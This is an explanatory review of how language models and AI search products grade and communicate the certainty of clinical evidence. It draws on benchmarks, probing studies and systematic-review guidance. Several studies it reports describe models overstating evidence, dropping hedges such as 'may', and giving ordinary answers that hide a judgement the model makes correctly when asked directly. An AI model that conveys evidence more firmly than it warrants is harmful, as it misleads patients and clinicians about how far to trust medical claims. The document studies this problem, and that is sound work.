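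GRADE's terms keep changing. Whaley and colleagues explain that "dissemination bias" has replaced "publication bias" in the official guidance and now also covers reporting bias, which used to belong under risk of bias. Risk of bias is now called "limitations in study design and execution". Core GRADE keeps the older names. A program trained on old footnotes could therefore put selective reporting in a different domain from a program that follows the current guidance.

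Experts discuss each term in weekly public meetings and vote until nobody objects. The finished list then needs the support of 80% of voting Working Group members and final approval from its guidance group. As of September 2025, the Working Group had not yet endorsed the list.

The ontology will standardise the terms but not the judgements behind them, so anyone combining grades from two programs would also need to know which threshold each program used.

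## Do question-answering systems convey how strong the evidence is?

Question-answering systems often make evidence sound stronger than it is. When they find a systematic review that states a GRADE rating, they can usually give roughly the right level of certainty, but many describe the effect more firmly than that level allows. When they have only the individual studies, they tend not to say that the evidence is too uncertain to support an answer.

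Wording matters more in question-answering systems than in software that grades evidence for reviewers, because that software shows the rating separately. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a drug works usually gets a few paragraphs of prose, and words like "may" and "probably" might be the only indication of how strong the evidence is.

### Drawing a conclusion from the same studies

Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, gave models the studies from Cochrane reviews and asked for the conclusion. Their benchmark, MedEvidence, has 284 questions from 100 reviews. Each question asks how an outcome with one treatment compares with the outcome with another, and the model can answer higher, lower, the same, "uncertain effect" or "insufficient data". The team kept a question only if the text given to the models included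 usable results from studies with at least 75% of the weight in the review's analysis.

The best of the 24 models, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers on 62% of questions, and GPT-4.1 matched them on 60%. All 24 models got the same 53 questions wrong. Extra medical training didn't improve accuracy and usually lowered it.

The models' accuracy rose steadily with the certainty of the evidence, and Polzak and colleagues concluded that the models lacked scepticism towards weak studies. The most direct support is that every model did badly on questions where the right answer was "uncertain effect". The models seldom chose that answer and often chose "no difference" instead.

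One of these questions was whether daily covid-19 testing of pupils and staff led to more infections than sending contacts home for ten days. There was one trial, and the Cochrane reviewers called its result inconclusive because many staff test results were missing and the confidence interval was wide. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference". It cited a rate ratio of 0.96 with an interval from 0.75 to 1.22, which is compatible with anything from a quarter fewer infections to about a fifth more. It didn't mention the missing data. It also used the figure for symptomatic infections, but the question was about all infections.

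Other evidence for the lack of scepticism is weaker. DeepSeek V3 scored 92% when all the individual studies agreed with the review's conclusion and 41% when none did. But the team determined whether each study agreed by asking DeepSeek V3 itself the same question with only that study. For a question with one study, this is close to running the same test twice.

The team also prompted models to consider each study's design and assign it a level of evidence, and DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell by nearly 20%. This doesn't show that models can't follow GRADE, because the prompt used a fixed ranking of study designs and had no rules for imprecision or inconsistency across studies. The prompt also had the models answer from their own summaries of the articles, which may have lost important details.

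Some of the models' errors are debatable. One question was about whether surgical drains prevent lymphocysts (pockets of fluid that can form after an operation). The reviewers pooled two trials and found no significant difference, so the benchmark's answer is "no difference". DeepSeek V3 answered "uncertain effect" because the trials conflicted. Under current GRADE guidance, a non-significant result doesn't establish that there is little or no difference, so the model's answer could be the better one if the confidence interval was wide.

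The benchmark also counts "reduces" and "may reduce" as the same answer, "lower", so a model can still get full marks when it treats low-certainty evidence as settled, which is the most common kind of overstatement.

### Do models know more than they say?

A model's internal representations might encode that a claim has weak support even when its answer doesn't mention it. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, looked for this gap in 22 open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect. They included general, medical and reasoning models with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters.

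The study used 20,611 short medical claims, each with one of four grades from high to very low. A simple classifier trained on 14,425 of the claims learned to predict the grade from a model's internal state, the long list of numbers the model produces as it reads a claim. On 3,093 new claims, the classifier was right 47% of the time for the typical model. When asked to state the grade itself, the typical model was right 22% of the time, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing.

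Tayebi Arasteh concludes that the models contain a signal of evidence strength that their output doesn't convey. However, 47% is less impressive given the mix of grades.

| Method | Correct grades |
|---|---|
| Models' stated grades | 22% |
| Always answering "very low" | 24% |
| Always answering "moderate" | 25% |
| Classifier reading the internal states | 47% |
| Always answering "low" | 49% |

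The classifier did more than pick the most common grade. Given one claim with a particular grade and one without it, it scored the first higher for that grade about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But a classifier that used only the words of the claim reached 79%, and adding the internal states to the words made it worse. The internal-state classifier had mostly learned which words go with which label. After training on two of the three grading systems in the data, it scored 52% on the third, which is close to guessing.

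The labels are a bigger problem, because about 96% of them aren't GRADE ratings. Those labels come from Trialstreamer, a database in which software estimates the probability that each trial has a low risk of bias. The study graded the top quarter of these trials "moderate", the middle half "low" and the bottom quarter "very low". A trial's grade therefore depended on how it compared with the other trials in the database, so the grades could have stayed the same even if every trial had been much better conducted.

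The classifier was trained on thousands of examples of this scheme. The models were given none, or eight in a second test, and no explanation that the grades were relative. They were also given only the claim, without the studies behind it. One example graded "very low" is that polished surfaces were insignificantly rougher than glazed ones. Another, graded "high", reads in full, "Screening for syphilis infection during pregnancy". A GRADE assessor couldn't grade either from the text alone, because it contains no confidence interval, trial methods or other studies to compare. A model could do so only if it had retained the evidence from training.

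Some of the other labels are wrong by GRADE's definitions. The US Preventive Services Task Force gives a service a C when it has at least moderate certainty that the benefit is small, and a D when it has at least moderate certainty that there is no net benefit. The study labels C and D grades as low and very low certainty, which confuses the certainty of the evidence with the recommendation.

Most of the "high" claims describe medical practices that a later trial overturned, and the study labels all of these claims false. But one of them says that lockable containers did not reduce pesticide poisoning in rural Sri Lanka, which is what the trial found.

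The models' stated grades also had almost no correlation with the labels. But the labels mostly reflect another program's ratings of single trials, so this is a weak test of whether a model could grade a body of evidence it had read. Tayebi Arasteh accepts that other prompts might narrow the gap and that proprietary models remain untested.

The study suggests using the classifier to flag weakly supported claims for a person to check. The classifier sorted claims into weak and strong with a typical accuracy of 71%, slightly lower than the 73% that flagging every claim would have achieved, because most of the claims were in the two lowest grades.

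A neighbouring field has better evidence that systems can judge something correctly but not say it plainly. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked six current proprietary systems whether anyone had already studied each of 40 research questions. The questions came from papers that a conference had just accepted as new, and the systems couldn't find those papers. When GPT-6 Astra had to answer yes or no, it correctly judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied, but in its ordinary answers it said so plainly for only 8%. The gap was smaller for the other five systems, but still at least 30 percentage points.

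This comparison is fairer because each system had the same papers for both answers. However, the standard for a "plain" answer was strict. An answer failed if it called the question open but said earlier work had done most of it, even though some new papers do add only a little. The test was also about whether research exists, not how far to trust it. Still, it shows that a system's ordinary answer can hide a judgement the system makes correctly when asked directly. The gap between the two answers tended to be larger in more capable models.

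### The right grade with the wrong wording

A similar problem appears when systems report GRADE ratings. *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) tested four open-weight models that could search medical databases and read abstracts. Each model answered 65 questions three times, for a total of 780 attempts. The questions came from Cochrane reviews published between July and October 2026. The instructions asked for the effect, the GRADE certainty and the reasons for that rating, and another language model marked the answers.

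The models named a certainty level within one step of the review's in 96% to 98% of attempts. This is a lenient test, because always answering "moderate" would pass on 55 of the 65 questions (85%). The models did better than that mainly because they found the Cochrane review itself in more than four fifths of attempts and could copy its grade.

The models' most frequent failure was wording that didn't match the certainty of the evidence, which occurred in 19% to 33% of attempts, depending on the model. Most of these answers still named an acceptable grade. For example, an answer might call the evidence low certainty but say that the treatment "makes little or no difference", when GRADE's standard wording for low-certainty evidence is that it *may* make little or no difference.

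| Certainty in the Cochrane review | Attempts without matching wording |
|---|---|
| High | 10% |
| Moderate | 29% |
| Low | 48% |
| Very low | 5% |

About 78% of the mismatched answers were too strong. The errors were most common where the correct wording depends on one word, "probably" or "may". Very low certainty may be easier to convey because its standard wording, "the evidence is very uncertain", is hard to shorten into a firm claim.

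Some of these failures may not matter to a doctor who knows GRADE. If an answer states the grade correctly, the doctor will understand how far to trust it. A patient probably won't, and may read only its first sentence. The marking was also strict about synonyms and rejected "appears to" for moderate certainty, though the developers of GRADE's wording had dropped "appears" too.

Gumus wrote the marking criteria alone and published these results before any doctor had checked the marking. But a second language model, from a different developer, marked the same answers and found almost the same rate of wording failures (28%, compared with 26%).

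Gumus also ran 40 of the questions with the Cochrane reviews hidden and the search restricted to papers available when the reviewers searched. Average scores fell from 0.82–0.88 out of 1 to 0.32–0.57. Part of the drop came from models that reached a message limit before answering. Doubling the limit for three models raised their scores but left most of the gap.

In a sample of 17 failed answers from this test, ten gave a lower certainty than the review and two overclaimed. This seems different from MedEvidence, where models were too ready to draw conclusions. The instructions may explain some of the difference, because Gumus asked for a GRADE rating and MedEvidence's basic prompt did not mention certainty. If a model had found only some of the trials, a low rating may also have been reasonable given what it found, even though it would understate the evidence that exists.

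### Summaries that drop the limits

Many people use a chatbot to summarise a paper they have already found. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three ways in which a summary can broaden a finding:

- It drops the quantity or group, so that a result about some patients becomes one about patients in general.
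- It changes the past tense to the present, so that "the drug reduced pain" becomes "the drug reduces pain".
- It turns a result into advice, such as "doctors should offer the drug".

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained at least one of these broad conclusions. Most models' summaries contained many more, and asking the models to be accurate often increased the number further.

| Text | Broad conclusions, simple prompt | Broad conclusions, prompt asking for accuracy |
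|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | Not applicable |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

The team also compared models' summaries of full medical articles with experts' summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The models' summaries had 4.85 times the odds of containing a broad conclusion (confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The experts' summaries were not clearly broader than the articles. A setting that makes a model's output less random reduced the odds by 76%, but users usually can't change that setting in an ordinary chat window.

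These figures measure how faithful a summary is to the original text, and a broad conclusion isn't necessarily wrong. GRADE's own wording for high-certainty evidence, "X reduces the outcome", would count as a broad conclusion here because it is in the present tense and names no particular group. Peters and Chin-Yee didn't judge whether the evidence justified each statement. But most single studies don't justify a conclusion that firm, and a reader of the summary can't see what the original text said. *Generics in science communication*, a follow-up by Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025), reports that laypeople, scientists and language models interpret statements like "statins reduce cardiovascular events" differently.

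In Zyskind's tests, newer models still overstated what papers establish. On the 40 new research questions, the systems claimed 43 times that a paper they cited had answered or nearly answered the question, and 34 of these claims were wrong. When the systems checked the papers separately, they rejected 31 of those 34 claims.

Telling a model to state its judgement first raised the share of plain answers across the six systems only from 52% to 63%, because later sentences still made the question sound partly answered. Zyskind raised the share to 92% by putting each system's yes-or-no judgement and its checks of the papers into a fixed template.

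### Evidence-search products

Research search tools give readers more clues about the evidence than a general chatbot usually does. For yes-or-no questions, Consensus has a "Consensus Meter" that shows how many of the papers it found point towards each answer. It also tags papers with details such as their study design. Elicit extracts details such as design and sample size into a table for comparison. OpenEvidence, aimed at doctors, cites the papers behind its answers.

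These features mostly describe individual papers, whereas GRADE rates all the evidence on one outcome. A tag that identifies a randomised trial shows where GRADE's rating would start, but not whether the trial was biased, too small or contradicted by others.

Counting papers can be more misleading than showing no summary. It gives a trial of 50 people the same weight as one of 5,000 and omits unpublished trials. For the antidepressant trials described earlier, a count of published papers would show 94% in favour, although regulators judged only 51% of all the trials positive.

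Lack of access to the full text also limits what a product can assess. Polzak and colleagues noted in 2025 that many systems for answering medical questions relied only on abstracts, and cited OpenEvidence as an example. An abstract rarely explains how a trial concealed its assignments or dealt with missing data, so a system that uses only abstracts has little basis for assessing risk of bias.

The main independent test of these products is Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*. The team compared answers from consumer products, including OpenEvidence and Google's AI Overview, with the conclusions of Cochrane reviews. Software split each answer and each conclusion into single facts and calculated two scores:

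precision = share of the answer's facts that the review supports × (1 − share that it contradicts)

recall = share of the facts in Cochrane's conclusion that the answer includes

The products' combined F1 scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.52 out of 1, even though they could look up the reviews. Jung and colleagues found that the products' answers were often incomplete and sometimes contradicted the review. Eight research models and agents did worse when the team blocked their access to Cochrane reviews, and the best scored 0.34.

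An F1 of 0.52 doesn't mean that half the answer is false. Suppose an answer contains ten facts, and the review supports six, contradicts one and doesn't mention the other three. Its precision is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. If it also includes half the facts in Cochrane's conclusion, its F1 is:

2 × 0.54 × 0.5 / (0.54 + 0.5) ≈ 0.52

The three facts that aren't in the review could be true and useful. The one contradiction could be dangerous, but the score doesn't show whether it concerns a minor detail or the main result. The scores also depend on difficult judgements, since two experts who checked a sample of facts for precision agreed on only 69% of them. F1 doesn't measure certainty separately, so a product could get most of the facts right and still leave out the "may" that a patient needs to judge how far to trust them.

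## What would a system need to reproduce the grades faithfully?

To grade evidence faithfully, a system would need everything a careful review team uses, including the trials' protocols and a stated threshold. It would also need to show how each grade follows from that information.

### Three aims that need different tests

Developers might want a system to match published grades, to follow GRADE's method, or to predict which findings will hold up.

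Matching the reviewers' grades is the easiest to measure, since researchers only have to compare them with the system's. But a system that finds the Cochrane review and copies its grade will score almost perfectly, and it won't be able to grade the evidence on a question that nobody has reviewed. It will also repeat any mistakes the reviewers made.

A system is faithful if it reaches the grade by applying GRADE's rules to the evidence GRADE uses. Researchers can test this by editing a trial report to say that staff could see the next treatment assignment. A faithful system will raise the risk of bias for randomisation and leave the other bias domains unchanged. A system that has only learned that large trials in famous journals usually get good ratings won't change its ratings.

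To test how well a system predicts which findings will hold up, researchers have to wait for new trials. A system that followed GRADE perfectly might still predict badly, because in the sample of updated Cochrane reviews, moderate-certainty findings held up no more often than very low-certainty ones. A system trained only to predict might do better by using clues that GRADE ignores, such as how surprising a result is. Its ratings wouldn't be GRADE ratings, though, and its developers shouldn't present them as such.

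Fidelity matters most for a system that is supposed to use GRADE, because a reader who disagrees with a grade can challenge it only if the system shows the steps that actually produced it.

### The requirements in working order

1. Fix the question and the outcome. "Is exercise good for arthritis?" could be about pain, falls or deaths, over weeks or years, and each has its own grade. If the user hasn't specified, the system should ask or state what it assumed.

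2. Set the threshold before looking at the results. Without one, the system can't judge imprecision, and the same data can support opposite conclusions.

3. Search for every relevant study, including registered trials that never reported results. Missing trials can change both the pooled estimate and the judgement about publication bias. Ranking abstracts and reading only the top ones is risky. Garrison (2026) found that GPT-5 and a specialised tool ranked some studies that belonged in Cochrane reviews too low, so people still had to check every abstract.

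4. Get the full reports, protocols and registry entries. Abstracts alone aren't enough for judging risk of bias, and checking for selective reporting requires the original analysis plan.

5. Quote the passage behind every answer about a trial. Otherwise a reader can't tell whether the system misread the report or judged it differently. Ordinary code can confirm that the quotation appears in the document, which catches invented ones. It can't confirm that the quotation supports the answer.

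6. Run the decision rules as code. Language models often give a judgement that contradicts their own answers, and code removes that kind of error. It should also do the arithmetic, such as pooling results and comparing the interval with the threshold.

7. Confine judgement to marked points. Some questions have no computable answer, such as whether sicker patients were likelier to drop out. The system should label these as judgements and show what the grade would be if the answer were different. A developer who replaces them with a fixed cut-off hasn't removed the judgement, only made it once for every review.

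8. Give a reason for each reduction in the grade. This lets readers undo a reduction they disagree with, and makes it easier to notice when one flaw has lowered the grade twice.

9. Take the wording from the grade. A system can name the right grade and still describe the effect too firmly, so a template should supply "probably" or "may".

10. Update the grade when studies appear or journals retract them. The University of Cambridge's *Will AI speed up literature reviews or derail them entirely* reports that systematic reviews already cite retracted papers unknowingly, and that most remain uncorrected even a year after notification. A system that has stored its inputs can delete a retracted trial and rerun the code at once. It should also recheck indirectness when circumstances change, as they did for the covid-19 antibody drugs when omicron arrived.

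Sousa-Pinto and colleagues are building decision rules and human oversight into GRADErater, so the official tool should meet some of these requirements. A question-answering system has to meet all of them, usually without a review team to supply the question, the threshold or the studies.

### Copying a grade or making a new one

When a good Cochrane review already answers the question, a system should usually reuse its grade. The reviewers may have spent months on the evidence and obtained unpublished details from the original researchers. Cochrane makes much of this work available in machine-readable form. Its *Data and tools* page lists study results, pooled estimates and risk-of-bias judgements with the support for each judgement.

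A copied grade can mislead in several ways, even if it was right when the reviewers assigned it:

- New trials have appeared since the reviewers' last search, or a journal has retracted an old one.
- The user cares about a different threshold, or the review doesn't state one.
- The user's baseline risk is much higher or lower, which changes the absolute effect.
- The review answers a neighbouring question, such as whether promoting masks works instead of whether wearing them does.
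- The reviewers followed older guidance, such as the 2011 rules for imprecision.

A system can often reuse part of the work in these cases. If only the threshold has changed, it can keep the trial-level judgements and regrade imprecision. If the outcome has changed, it needs new risk-of-bias judgements as well. The system should report whether it produced the grade itself or took it from Cochrane, and include the date of the last search for a Cochrane grade.

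### One question from start to finish

Suppose a man who has had one kidney stone asks whether a daily tablet would prevent another. The tablet and its trials are invented.

The system first defines the question as whether the tablet, compared with a placebo, prevents another painful stone within three years in adults who have had one previous stone. It explains that the tablet upsets some people's stomachs. When it asks how many people in 1,000 would have to avoid a stone for the tablet to be worth taking, he says 40.

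The system finds five trials with 2,400 participants, plus a registered trial of 80 people that finished but never reported its results. It reads the reports and protocols, answers RoB 2's questions with a quoted passage for each answer, and follows the tool's flowcharts. Three trials, with 70% of the weight, are at high risk of bias because many people missed the final visit, and those who had another stone may have been more likely to go elsewhere for care.

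The pooled risk ratio is 0.75 (0.63 to 0.89). About 200 in 1,000 people like him would have another stone without treatment, so the tablet would prevent about 50 stones per 1,000 people (22 to 74). The system then goes through the GRADE domains:

- Risk of bias: down one level, because high-risk trials carry 70% of the weight, above either of Core GRADE's cut-offs.
- Inconsistency: no change, because the trials' results are similar.
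- Indirectness: no change, because the participants resemble him.
- Imprecision: down one level, because the interval includes benefits smaller than 40 per 1,000.
- Publication bias: undetected, because 80 more people are unlikely to change the result.

The evidence falls from high to low. The answer should display something like this:

| Part of the answer | What the user sees |
|---|---|
| Conclusion | The tablet may lower your risk of another stone by an amount that matters to you |
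| Effect | 200 in 1,000 people have another stone without it, and about 150 with it (126 to 178) |
| Certainty | Low, for a reduction of at least 40 per 1,000 |
| Reasons | Many people missed the final visit; the true benefit could be smaller than 40 |
| What could change the grade | Whether the missing people in one large trial were likelier to have had a stone |
| Source | This system's own grade, with the date of its last search |

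The fifth row is included because repeated runs disagreed about that trial, which has 25% of the weight. If it were at low risk of bias, the high-risk trials would have only 45% of the weight. Assuming the high-risk trials had results similar to those of the other trials, the system wouldn't rate down for bias and the grade would be moderate.

The system doesn't need to reread anything if the man changes his threshold or if his baseline risk turns out to be higher, perhaps because he has a condition that causes stones.

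| Smallest benefit worth having, per 1,000 | Baseline risk, per 1,000 | Stones prevented, per 1,000 | Grade | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 50 (22 to 74) | Moderate | The tablet probably lowers your risk by a worthwhile amount |
| 40 | 200 | 50 (22 to 74) | Low | The tablet may lower your risk by a worthwhile amount |
| 100 | 200 | 50 (22 to 74) | Moderate | The tablet probably doesn't lower your risk by as much as you want |
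| 40 | 400 | 100 (44 to 148) | Moderate | The tablet probably lowers your risk by a worthwhile amount |

In the third row, GRADE's standard claim would be that the tablet has "little or no effect". A patient could easily take this to mean the tablet doesn't work, when it probably prevents one stone in every 20 people. The answer should therefore keep the numbers and the threshold next to the conclusion.

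A system can reasonably let a patient try several thresholds after seeing the results, because he is only working out what he wants, whereas a review team that did the same could be picking the claim it liked best. If the patient has no threshold in mind, the system can set it at no effect and report that it did. The conclusion would then be that the tablet probably lowers the risk.

### When the system should defer

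A system can run a question several times, or put it to several models, and pass it to a person when the answers differ. *Benchmarking Human-AI Collaboration for Common Evidence Appraisal Tools* (Woelfle et al., 2024) tested this approach. Five language models applied two checklists for systematic reviews, PRISMA (reporting) and AMSTAR (methods), to 112 reviews. They also applied PRECIS-2, which describes how closely a trial resembles ordinary care, to 56 trials. The team treated the human raters' consensus as the correct answer and deferred any item on which the raters being combined disagreed.

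| Tool | One person | Best single model | Several models (share deferred) | Person and model (share deferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISMA | 89% | 70% | 75–88% (4–74%) | 89–96% (25–35%) |
| AMSTAR | 89% | 74% | 74–89% (6–84%) | 91–95% (27–30%) |
| PRECIS-2 | 75% | 55% | 64–79% (29–88%) | 80–86% (71–76%) |

The accuracy in the last two columns excludes deferred items. For every 100 PRISMA items, a person and a model would leave 25 to 35 for someone else to settle, and three to eight of the answers they agreed on would be wrong. On PRECIS-2 they disagreed so often that the model saved little work.

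This study used old models and did not test them on RoB 2 or GRADE. Newer models would probably need to defer less. But of the three tools it did test, PRECIS-2 seems closest to the hard parts of grading, because it also depends on judgement about a trial's design.

Deferring to experts when models disagree only catches errors that cause a disagreement. Suppose two models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 18% of questions and are both wrong on 1%. If they make exactly the same errors, they never disagree and are both wrong on 10%. A low deferral rate can therefore be a sign of shared errors. *GUIDE* (2026), a system for producing clinical guidelines, has two AI agents rate certainty in parallel and calls in experts when they differ. This works best if the agents make different errors, which is hard to ensure if they run on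 the same model.

A system could save experts' time by sending them only the disputes that affect the grade. In the kidney-stone example, the grade depends on the dispute about the large trial. It wouldn't depend on a similar dispute about a trial with 2% of the weight, and code can check this by working out the grade with each answer.

If the system can't open the full papers for the trials that carry most of the weight in a meta-analysis, it should report that it couldn't grade the evidence. Rating the evidence "very low certainty" would be wrong, because the trials might be excellent.

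### A fair test

Researchers could start by testing the system on about 100 outcomes from reviews published after the model's training data ended, so that the model is less likely to have seen the ratings. Flemyng and Lenkewitz, in *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, compare the problem to two medical students, one who scored 95% on an exam after seeing a leaked copy and one who scored 68% without cheating. The second score is better evidence of what the student knows. A new review may still include old trials whose ratings are online, so researchers would also have to block the system from looking them up.

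Several human panels should then grade each outcome independently, with the same documents, question and threshold as the system. Researchers would compare how often the system agrees with the panels to how often the panels agree with each other. If the panels agree with each other 70% of the time and the system agrees with them 68% of the time, it is performing about as well as another panel. With only one panel, researchers couldn't measure how often panels disagree, so 68% agreement would look like a failure rate of nearly a third.

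Evaluations should score a system separately on each bias domain and each GRADE domain. If a system misses a risk-of-bias problem and wrongly downgrades for imprecision, the errors can cancel out and leave the overall grade correct, so a single overall score would hide both.

Altered trial reports would test fidelity most directly. Take a report in which a remote computer service concealed the assignments and the groups were similar at the start:

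| Change to the report | Correct judgement for randomisation |
|---|---|
| None | Low risk |
| Delete every mention of how the trial concealed assignments | Some concerns |
| Replace it with a list that the enrolling staff could read | High risk |
| Change the journal and the authors' names | Low risk |

The judgements in the other bias domains should stay the same each time. Researchers would have to edit every mention of concealment in the report, including those in the abstract and any checklist. This test needs no human consensus on the trial's overall quality, because the researchers know what they changed. It also exposes a system that has memorised the published rating. It works less well for predictions, such as whether knowing the treatment influenced patients' pain scores, because people disagree about the right answer even when they know what changed.

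Repeated runs would show how much a system's answers vary. According to Gartlehner's slides, *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*, Cochrane's CESAR project plans to run each fully automated task ten times within a day. *Evaluating the Methodological Quality of Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Systematic Reviews*, the protocol for another study, specifies five runs per model for its test of abstract screening. Its risk-of-bias test compares models with two blinded human raters, domain by domain.

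CESAR is also a good model for deciding which errors matter. Its researchers classify an error as major if it could lead to wrong conclusions, and they trace the effects of errors on the meta-analysis and the certainty rating. But according to the CESAR protocol, the study tests only screening and data extraction, so it can't show whether a tool can judge risk of bias or apply GRADE.

Prediction needs a separate test, and the system would have to attach a probability to each claim. Researchers could ask how likely it is that the effect will still be on the same side of the threshold after the next large, well-run trial, then score the forecasts:

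score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim holds and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the claim holds and 0.64 if it doesn't, while answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The new trials need better methods than the old ones, or the test will reward a system for predicting that the new trials will repeat the old ones' bias.

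### What the RAISE guidance and the joint position require

The main guidance on using AI in systematic reviews is RAISE (Responsible AI use in Evidence Synthesis). It was first posted in September 2024 and expanded to three papers in 2025 (Thomas and Hair, *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*). In November 2025, Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence (CEE), which all produce reviews, jointly backed its aims in *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025).

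Under the joint position, review authors may use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the rigour or integrity of their review. They remain responsible for everything in it and must keep AI under human oversight. They should report any AI that makes or suggests judgements, and the statement specifically includes risk of bias, individual GRADE domains and overall certainty ratings. The report should give:

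- the tool's name, version and date of use
- what the authors used it for
- the evidence that it works, including for this particular review
- its limitations
- any interest the authors have in it

The organisations ask developers to publish how their tool works, how they trained and tested it, and where it performs badly. Flemyng and colleagues recommend looking for evaluations by independent researchers as well.

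RAISE also has a framework for deciding whether to adopt a tool. Reviewers consider its purpose, its training and test data, its measured performance, whether their team can use it properly, and its legal terms and transparency. They then decide to use it, use it with extra safeguards, or not use it. Flemyng and Lenkewitz advise reviewers to consider not using a tool if the only evidence for its performance comes from its developer, as is the case for most tools that assign GRADE ratings.

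The guidance doesn't set a pass mark. Cochrane acknowledges in *Recommendations and guidance on responsible AI in evidence synthesis* that the field has no consensus on how correct a review should be, even when only people work on it. CESAR had to choose its own limits and will, for example, drop a data-extraction tool with a sensitivity below 90%.

The gap is larger for question-answering systems. The joint position applies to people who write reviews for the four organisations. A company whose chatbot tells a patient that a drug works isn't writing a review, and the organisations can only urge developers to follow RAISE.

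### Should a person still approve the result?

The best case for automating more comes from otto-SR, a system that uses language models for several stages of a review. Christian Cao and colleagues first described it in a June 2025 preprint, *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*. A later version compares otto-SR with graduate-level researchers.

| Task | otto-SR | People |
|---|---|---|
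| Finding eligible studies (sensitivity) | 96.7% | 81.7% |
| Rejecting ineligible studies (specificity) | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Extracting data (accuracy) | 93.1% | 79.7% |

These differences are large enough to affect a grade. If a meta-analysis needs four numbers from a trial and errors are independent, otto-SR would get all four right 75% of the time (0.931⁴) and people 40% of the time. *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) cites research suggesting that about 15% of the data items in published reviews contain errors, though most are minor.

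Cao's team also used otto-SR to update 12 Cochrane reviews and found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. Two results became statistically significant, and one stopped being significant. Anyone who had copied the old conclusions from those three reviews could have been misled. In a 2026 conference abstract, Cao said the update took two days, compared with about 12 years of traditional work, and called the performance "superhuman". *Why can't epidemiology be automated (yet)?* points out that the 12-year figure assumes one year per review.

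But two reviewers verified the screening and extraction before the meta-analyses in the later version, and the two days don't appear to include that work. Checking made sense because, at a specificity of 97.9%, a system screening all 146,276 citations would wrongly accept about 3,000.

The later version also reports near-perfect agreement on RoB 2 (0.98), far higher than in any other test. The figure isn't comparable with most of the other results, because it is a weighted Gwet's coefficient and adjudicators had reviewed the published ratings before the comparison. The study didn't test GRADE ratings.

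Cochrane's editor-in-chief takes the opposite view in Nature's *Why AI can't be trusted to write scientific reviews*. Cochrane has been testing tools for screening and extraction, and so far the whole process has taken longer than doing the work by hand, partly because the tools and the people need long training. According to the column, private companies make most of the tools and keep their workings secret, so nobody can check whether a tool favours trials with good results for a particular drug. Guyatt thinks rating certainty with AI will need major input from someone who understands GRADE deeply, though he accepts that this may change.

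Requiring a reviewer's signature doesn't ensure that anyone reads the trial, since a tired reviewer may accept whatever the software suggests. People also seem to face a lower standard than software. CESAR will drop a screening tool if its sensitivity is below 80%, or if the upper limit of its confidence interval is below 95%. The researchers in Cao's study had a sensitivity of 81.7%, so they would pass the first test but probably fail the second.

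The case for human approval is weakest for extracting numbers, where software can be more accurate than people and others can check the answer against the report. It is much stronger for setting thresholds and making predictions about bias, where there may be no right answer to look up and someone has to defend the choice. A mistake in widely used software would also recur in every review that relied on it, whereas different teams tend to make different mistakes.

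No expert could approve every answer a chatbot gives, but people could approve the trial-level judgements once and store them. Code could then apply each user's threshold and baseline risk. The editor-in-chief proposes something similar for the earlier steps, in which AI would build a shared database of, say, all malaria treatment studies and people would verify it. In the kidney-stone example, an expert would have to settle the dispute about the large trial only once, and every later answer would use that decision.
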